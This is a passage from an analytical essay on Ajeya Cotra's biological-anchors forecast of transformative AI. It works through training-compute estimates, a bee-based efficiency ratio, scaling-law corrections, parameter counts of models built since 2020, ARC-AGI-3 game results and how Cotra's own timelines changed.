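| 0.1 | Cotra's judgment | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

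The choice of ratio changes the parameter count by a factor of 10,000 from the top row to the bottom, and the conversion from FLOP/s to parameters is equally uncertain within every row. So even a perfect measurement of the ratio would leave a wide range of parameter counts.

### What training would cost

Cotra estimates the amount of data from the parameter count, using training results available in 2020. With her numbers filled in, the training formula is

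training FLOP = horizon in seconds × FLOP per subjective second × 1,700 × parameters^0.8

The last two terms give the number of pieces of feedback the model needs. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. With a horizon of one second,

1 × 10¹⁶ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP

The model would train on about 20 million years of experience at a human pace. At the optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost $65 trillion, or roughly three times the annual output of the United States.

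A longer horizon multiplies the training compute required. Cotra's short, medium and long horizons have medians of about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year, which give roughly 2 × 10³², 2 × 10³⁵ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP when multiplied by the medians of the other inputs. Her published compute medians are somewhat lower, at about 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP. She combined whole probability distributions, so her results don't have to equal the product of the input medians.

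By this formula, a model ten times larger takes about 63 times as much compute to train, close to Cotra's rule of thumb of 100. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 1,000 makes the model 10,000 times smaller and cuts the training compute by a factor of about 16 million.

At Shor's ratio and a one-second horizon, training takes only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or $4 million at the 2020 price. Cotra had already given no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, because some company would probably have trained a transformative model if it were so cheap.

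Cotra had also considered nearly this case, and thought a model of 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s with a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds was the most plausible way for the lifetime anchor to be right. She found the short horizon somewhat unlikely. She found the small model quite unlikely, because it would mean that people had designed networks much more efficient than brains. Shor's ratio is evidence for the small model, the part she doubted more. Anyone who accepts the ratio at face value has to suppose that the horizon is much longer than a second, or that something other than computation was missing in 2020.

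### Later results on training data

Two years after Cotra's draft, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) changed the usual estimate of how much data a model needs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that parameters and data should increase in equal proportion as the computing budget grows, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

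Because Cotra's exponent is 0.8, the data per parameter shrinks as the model grows. Her formula gives about 22 pieces of feedback per parameter for the 3-billion-parameter model in her video-game example, but about 2 for the model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If one token counts as one piece of feedback, the two rules agree at about 4 billion parameters, and above that size Cotra's gives too little data.

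| Efficiency ratio | Training FLOP, Cotra's data term | Training FLOP, 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ |
| 20 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.4 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.1 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10³¹ |

Both columns use a one-second horizon. The change hardly matters for a small model, but it raises the training compute for Cotra's own model about ninefold. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the DeepMind data and found errors in one of the three methods Hoffmann's team had used, but their corrected fit also gave about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use far more data than that, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. The rule describes how to use a given amount of training compute well, so it can't determine the size of a transformative model.

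Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling results, instead of a comparison with the brain, to bound the computation needed to train a transformative model. It then projects investment, hardware and algorithms much as Cotra did. One forecaster, drawing partly on this approach, gave a central estimate of 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. At 20 tokens per parameter and the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that much computation would train a model with about 9 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

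That is three times Cotra's median, and it was reached without estimating what a brain computes. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the forecaster's standard deviation was about three orders of magnitude in training computation. This corresponds to 1.5 orders of magnitude in parameter count, or a factor of about 30 either way.

### From a training cost to a year

According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years and the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, until that price had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She expected spending on the largest run to grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Her model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The probability doesn't reach 90% until after 2100.

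Shor put her smaller model into this calculation and kept Cotra's other inputs, which moved the median from about 2050 to about 2035. The result surprised her because she had expected bees to do better than the classifiers, but she advised readers to move their estimates only to about 2045. Rohin Shah, who guessed a ratio of 20, also thought the date would move to about 2045.

A model 10,000 times smaller changes the forecast by only fifteen years, partly because Cotra's rates together make the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grow about 2.5-fold per year after 2025. At that pace, a 16-million-fold increase takes about 18 years. The change is also limited because a quarter of the weight in her forecast doesn't depend on model size, and the genome anchor, whose parameter count stays the same, falls only 10,000-fold.

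A simplified version of the model shows how the ratio and the horizon interact. It uses single numbers instead of distributions. It assumes a $1 billion training run in 2025 and Cotra's rates from then on, with algorithms improving twofold every 2.5 years. These dates are also this report's own calculations.

| Horizon | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2034 | 2024 | 2020 |
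| 8.8 hours | 2047 | 2035 | 2027 |
| 1 year | 2059 | 2043 | 2035 |

Changing the horizon shifts the estimated date about as much as changing the ratio does. Two of the dates have already passed without transformative AI, which counts against combining a high ratio with a very short horizon. The bee comparison can't help estimate the horizon, because a bee that chooses a picture finds out within seconds whether there is any sugar.

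Dates in this framework tend to move less than the inputs because growth is exponential. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander changed the weights on Cotra's anchors, cut maximum spending tenfold, lowered economic growth and altered the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of his changes moved the date in opposite directions, so this doesn't show that every input has little effect on it.

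The forecast date depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute, which counts both extra computation and better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold per year. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model succeeded hers, had forecast 3.6-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency grew about 3-fold per year instead of the forecast 1.3-fold or so. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Cotra had moved her own date to 2040 by 2022.

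In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's code with different inputs and reached a similar date. His median for human-level AI became 2030 or earlier, though he was unsure how much weight the whole approach deserved.

Faster growth makes the efficiency ratio less important. At 10.7-fold per year, the gap between a ratio of 0.1 and a ratio of 1,000 takes about 7 years to cross instead of 18. It also makes the date of the measurement important. Shor's classifier was published in 2019, so it goes with a projection that starts around 2020. A forecaster who measures the ratio on a network from 2026 must also start the projection in 2026, or they will count the same progress in algorithms twice.

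### How far a noisy ratio should move a forecast

Shor's advice to move to 2045 amounts to taking a third of the change her ratio implied. She didn't derive that fraction, but some discount is right. A forecaster already has some idea of how large the model should be before the comparison, and an unreliable measurement shouldn't completely replace it.

The weighting is easiest on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio of 0.1 becomes −1 and a ratio of 1,000 becomes 3. Suppose a forecaster starts with Cotra's 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The forecaster treats Shor's 1,000 as a noisy guide to the ratio for transformative work, with a standard deviation of 3. If both errors follow a bell curve on this scale and are independent, each estimate gets a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation. That is 0.44 for Cotra's and 0.11 for Shor's, or 80% and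 20% of the total:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2

The ratio is then about 0.6, which gives a model of 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with about 5 × 10¹³ parameters. This model is about six times smaller than Cotra's, instead of 10,000 times. Training it takes about 28 times less compute, which at Cotra's rates brings the date forward by about four years, to 2046. The combined standard deviation is 1.3 orders of magnitude, so the forecaster is barely more certain than before.

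The logarithmic scale matters because, with numbers this far apart, an ordinary average depends on whether the forecaster averages the ratios or the model sizes. Averaging the ratios with the same weights gives 200, and so a model of 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Averaging the two model sizes with those weights gives 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1,600 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, both calculations give the same answer.

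The discount also makes the dispute over Shor's arithmetic less important. With the same weights, a ratio of 20 gives 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a ratio of 4 gives 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Correcting the classifier's FLOP count changes Shor's implied model size by a factor of 50, but changes the weighted estimate only by a factor of about two.

The standard deviation of 3 is a judgment. It would be too large if the only uncertainty were in counting FLOP, because errors that affect bee and human neurons alike cancel out. Most of it covers the uncertainty in extrapolating from one insect on one task to human work, and no measurement on bees can show how large that error is. With a standard deviation of 2, the bee result would get 36% of the weight, close to Shor's one-third.

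A forecaster also has reason to give Shor's ratio less weight. The calculation assumes that the bee comparison is independent of Cotra's estimate, but Cotra had already argued that vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Her estimate of 0.1 therefore includes some evidence from bees, and giving Shor's ratio its full weight would count part of that evidence twice.

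## How the predicted sizes compare with the models built since 2020

Cotra's video-game example is easier to check against later models than her estimate for transformative AI, because it links a specific ability to a model size based on animal brains. She estimated that a model able to learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person would fall between a bee and a mouse in size, using 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. With a one-hour horizon, training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

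GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold annual growth in training computation since then. At that rate, the largest training run would pass Cotra's total in late 2023. Developers reached it slightly sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Cotra misprinted the parameter count as 10¹¹. Using that number would raise the total to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the cost to about $4 billion, and would delay the predicted date by about two years, to around the start of 2026.

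### Learning unfamiliar games

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra said she would count it as a success if developers trained a model on a range of video games and it then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours. She didn't count EfficientZero, a program that took a couple of hours per game to learn facts, such as which way the paddle moves, that a person works out in a minute or less.

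ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to her test. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human baseline. They attempted roughly nine games in a 90-minute session, or about one every ten minutes. The benchmark measures whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

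The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. Nine months later, the best models had nearly perfect scores in one of the two test setups.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | below 1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
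| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The developer's tools also preserve its hidden reasoning. With these tools, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, which makes it a fairly demanding standard. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the standard, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice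 could then dominate the comparison.

By this measure, models now learn new games at least as fast as people do. But the games are easier than what Cotra had in mind, because they take ten minutes instead of hours, require no quick reactions, and involve no chance. Developers could also train on similar puzzles once the format was public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

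It is harder to say whether Cotra's number was right. If she had set the horizon at ten minutes to match these games, her total would have been only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet models trained with several times that much computation still scored below 1% in March 2026. This doesn't refute her, because she was estimating the computation needed to train a model directly on learning games, and developers had used nearly all of theirs for other things. The later successes don't confirm her figure either, because a very large model's ability to learn games is little evidence of how small a model could do the same.

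Small models are a better test of the size Cotra chose. ARC Prize (2026) describes the first milestone in its open-source contest, which ended on June 30. The winner, Tufa Labs' system The Duck, plays by writing and running short Python programs. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and the second- and third-place teams used Gemma-4-31B. If Qwen uses every parameter on each token, it does about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. At a human reading pace of about four tokens per second, that is 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which is twice Cotra's figure and between the estimates for a bee and a mouse.

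Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. If the final system used a model of about the same size, Cotra's guess was good, at least for short puzzle games. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If it trained the 27-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text, the training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of Cotra's total. But this excludes the computation used to train any larger models whose output it may have learned from.

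Her reasoning from animals deserves only modest credit for this. The range from bee to mouse covers nearly two orders of magnitude, and she chose a point inside it by judgment. She also doubted that models much smaller than a mouse brain could learn complex new behaviour. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles. Those puzzles require no exploration, so the result doesn't contradict her, but it suggests that a model much smaller than a bee's brain may be able to learn a new rule.

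### Parameter counts since 2020

Cotra's median for a transformative model was 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. No developer has announced a model near that size. The table is based on developers' published sizes, a pace of four tokens per second, and the assumption that the Qwen model uses all its parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | FLOP per subjective second |
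|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3 × 10¹² |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (2026) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Cotra's median | 300 trillion | | 10¹⁶ |

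For Kimi K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the calculation is 2 FLOP × 32 billion parameters × 4 tokens per second, or about 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. That is about 39,000 times smaller than Cotra's 10¹⁶, about a quarter of what Shor's ratio of 1,000 implies, and less than a fifth of GPT-3's figure, although Kimi K2 is far more capable than GPT-3.

Most developers of the strongest closed models don't disclose how large the models are. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated about 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much less than the 1.8 trillion that unconfirmed reports gave for the older GPT-4. The newest models could be larger, but training compute limits their size. If training compute grows 3.6-fold per year, the largest training run of 2026 would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train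 a model with about 2.4 trillion active parameters, which would use about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second when run. Many developers train on more text per parameter, which results in a smaller model with the same compute.

Even this generous figure is 500 times smaller than Cotra's median. It is also hard to raise, because under the same rule a budget ten times larger makes the model only about three times larger.

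### How sparse models blur the comparison

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 are mixtures of experts, which leave most of their parameters unused on any given token. Kimi K2 uses about 3% of its parameters, so its size depends heavily on whether one counts all of them or only those in use. Its total parameter count is about 300 times smaller than Cotra's median, the number in use is about 9,000 times smaller, and it does 39,000 times less computation.

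The gap is widest for computation because Cotra assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, whereas Kimi K2 does about 0.26, which is near the bottom of the range she allowed. A sparse model could therefore have her 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and use far less computation than she predicted. At Kimi K2's ratio, it would run at 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of her 10¹⁶.

Reki, the second-place team in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, encountered this difference when it started from a template built around gpt-oss-120b and replaced that model with Gemma-4-31B. Gemma is about a quarter of the size by total parameters, but if it uses all of them, it does about six times as much computation per token.

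### How long reasoning blurs it

GPT-3 answered questions straight away, so the computation per answer was roughly the size of the model times the length of the answer. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The computation per token is the same, but a model may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent working on a program may produce millions, so a small model can do a lot of computation on one problem.

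Cotra's subjective second doesn't suit reasoning models well, because it matches a model to a person by how much data each processes, and a reasoning model produces much of its own data. The alternative is to match them by task. Suppose a person needs 12 hours to write a program. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the person's brain performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If a model the size of Kimi K2 processes 10 million tokens to write the same program, it performs about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the efficiency ratio is about 70. If it needed 100 million tokens, the ratio would be about 7. At the reading pace, the ratio for the same model would be nearly 4,000.

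Matching by task is closer to what the bee comparison was meant to do, and it compares models with a human brain on work that people pay for. But it requires a published model size and token count for the same test, and for the strongest models the token count is sometimes published but the model size is not.

The amount of reasoning a task requires also depends on the software around the model. On the ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra solved both with and without access to its earlier reasoning, it used 49% fewer tokens with access. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the developer's tools, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting, which allows no separate reasoning. The model's size was the same throughout, so an efficiency ratio from either setup would partly measure its memory tools.

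### What models of this size can do

Cotra observed in 2020 that the tasks GPT-3 succeeded at would take a person less than a minute. Models in 2026 can do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The uncertainty range is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test has few long tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model completed 14 at least some of the time.

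Models have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

Measured in FLOP per subjective second, the open models in the table are mostly smaller than a mouse brain, and the largest plausible closed models are perhaps 20 times bigger than one. Few people in 2020 would have expected a system the size of a mouse brain to prove theorems. Cotra had no clear expectation either. In her 2022 update, she explained that her framework offered almost no guidance about the near future, because she had to ask "How good at coding would a mouse be" after generations of breeding for that purpose.

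These abilities favour the smaller size estimates, but less strongly than the gap would imply before adjusting for better algorithms. Cotra's median estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s was based on the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have since become about three times more efficient each year. Over six years, this reduces the required training computation about 700-fold. Since training computation grows with roughly the square of model size, a developer could use this reduction to make the model about 27 times smaller. Cotra's median for 2026 would then be about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is about 20 times the figure for the largest plausible model instead of 500 times.

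Training data account for another part of the gap. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 155,000 years to read. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update had argued that brains can't make up for a smaller size with more data in this way. An animal can only get more data by living longer or taking in more per second, so evolution may have built brains that are larger than they would need to be if data were easy to get. If so, a model much smaller than a brain could match it by training on far more data, and brain size would be a poor guide to the model size needed.

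Another reader objected that a larger brain learns faster from the same new data, and that this is what matters for general intelligence. Others disagreed about whether evolution should count as part of a brain's training, which would mean that brains use more data than they appear to. Both the original argument and the objection seem partly right. Today's models show that a small network trained on enormous amounts of text can reach expert level in some fields. But an efficiency ratio calculated from them would leave out how much data they needed to get there, as the comparison of bees with MetaOptNet did.

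### Uneven ability and the growth test

Someone who prefers Cotra's larger estimate can reply that these models are not transformative. The economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, and a model that proves theorems may still fail at things people find easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed, but no leading model could get past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in the official setup. If being good at everything requires a much larger model, we can't work out how large from a list of successes.

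That weakness had little to do with size. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish all six levels of the same game once it kept its reasoning between moves and could compress long histories. Other weaknesses remain. Planned Obsolescence says that AI systems still have worse research judgment and creativity than human researchers, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes a part on how AI still struggles to run a business. Nobody has shown whether these weaknesses would disappear in a larger model.

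Recent progress also owes a lot to factors other than size. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model (the network produced by training to predict text). It took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Size may still set a limit, but developers were evidently finding cheaper ways to improve their models before reaching it.

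The growth test is also a slow and indirect measure of ability. Companies need time to reorganise, and one commenter on Cotra's update expected governments to resist handing management decisions to machines. A model could be large enough for transformative work years before its effects appeared in economic statistics. So the absence of explosive growth is decent evidence that the models of 2023 were inadequate, but weaker evidence about models only a few months old.

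### Alexander's retrospective

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to the speed of algorithmic progress, not to the anchors. Effective computation was forecast to grow 3.6-fold per year but grew 10.7-fold. Real computation alone grew 3.6-fold per year, as much as the forecast for effective computation, and better algorithms multiplied that by another 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the forecasts left out.

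Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, six years of 3.6-fold annual growth give 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth give the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is about 700 times more.

Cotra had based her rate mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because she thought researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear scores than they would on transformative work. The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Even the original rate amounts to only about a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year. Cotra had also written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any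 other.

He argues that the choice of anchor mattered little, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and the forecast barely changes if only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days is used. The forecast also involves a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth but only 12 years at 10.7-fold. He leaves open whether the average of the anchors was a sound estimate or just lucky.

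His argument about horizons is less convincing. He rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and are now approaching tasks that take a day. But METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon concerns the delay before feedback in training. The two can differ greatly. Cotra's report gives the example of OpenAI's Dota program, which trained with a horizon of about two minutes but won 20-minute games because its excellent short-term tactics made up for mediocre strategy. A model that does 12-hour tasks may similarly have learned most of what it needs from feedback on much shorter stretches of work.

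The anchors also matter more for judging which sizes remain plausible. The next table gives the training computation for three efficiency ratios and three horizons, assuming 20 pieces of feedback per parameter and 2020 algorithms. If training runs reached the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, they have passed the combinations in bold.

| Efficiency ratio | 1 second | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
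| 0.1 | 6 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| 20 | **2 × 10²⁷** | 5 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 1,000 | **6 × 10²³** | **2 × 10²⁸** | 2 × 10³¹ |

Since transformative AI hasn't arrived, the small model sizes implied by the bee comparison look plausible only with a long horizon, while Cotra's large model remains possible even with a horizon of one second. Of the three entries in bold, the middle one in the bottom row is the least certain, because developers have mostly trained their models to predict text, with very little delay before feedback. Somebody could have afforded to train a model of that size with a horizon of 8.8 hours, but possibly nobody tried.

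Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who noticed in 2022 that Cotra had used single numbers instead of distributions for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Her wide uncertainty about the anchors therefore made it hard to see how much the predicted date depended on a rate she treated as known. The model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as today's typical forecasts predict.

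A reader of the Astral Codex Ten retrospective pointed out a problem with this explanation: none of the roughly five reasons Cotra gave for shortening her own forecast in 2022 was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The reader is right, though one of her reasons was that growing investment and automation would speed up research on both hardware and software. Her forecast moved in the right direction largely for reasons other than faster algorithmic progress, and it was still ten years later than the forecast Davidson's model gives with the corrected growth rates.

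### How Cotra's own views changed

In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that a model would only need to automate most of the work in AI research, rather than replace remote workers in general, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She lowered her estimates of both model size and horizon because one field should be easier to automate than all of them.

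Cotra also no longer thought that a transformative model had to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, the assumption that had made few-shot learning seem relevant. She now expected AI systems to speed up AI research before they could learn that efficiently, by doing programming tasks similar to their training data. If she is right, how quickly a bee or a classifier learns new categories is weaker evidence about transformative AI than Shor assumed. She therefore gave more weight to a language model of roughly brain size with a horizon of about a second. She also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold.

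Some of the new evidence pointed to a later date. DeepMind found that large models need more data than Cotra's formula assumed, which raised the computation needed to train a model of a given size. Commenters found it odd that a discovery about how to train models more efficiently should delay the forecast. The delay occurs only if the forecaster fixes the model's size in advance based on a brain, as Cotra did. A forecaster who instead asks how much computation a given level of performance requires would predict an earlier date.

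By 2026, Cotra was working at METR, and she based her forecasts for the year on the length of tasks that models could do rather than on brain size. In January, she predicted that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence, she also gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts in 2026. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half the time horizon she predicted, and by March she expected the best time horizon to exceed 100 hours by December.

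Cotra also had a new reason to doubt that very long horizons are necessary. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but teams routinely divide a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any length. She doubted this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. She still thought full automation of AI research was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out for that year.
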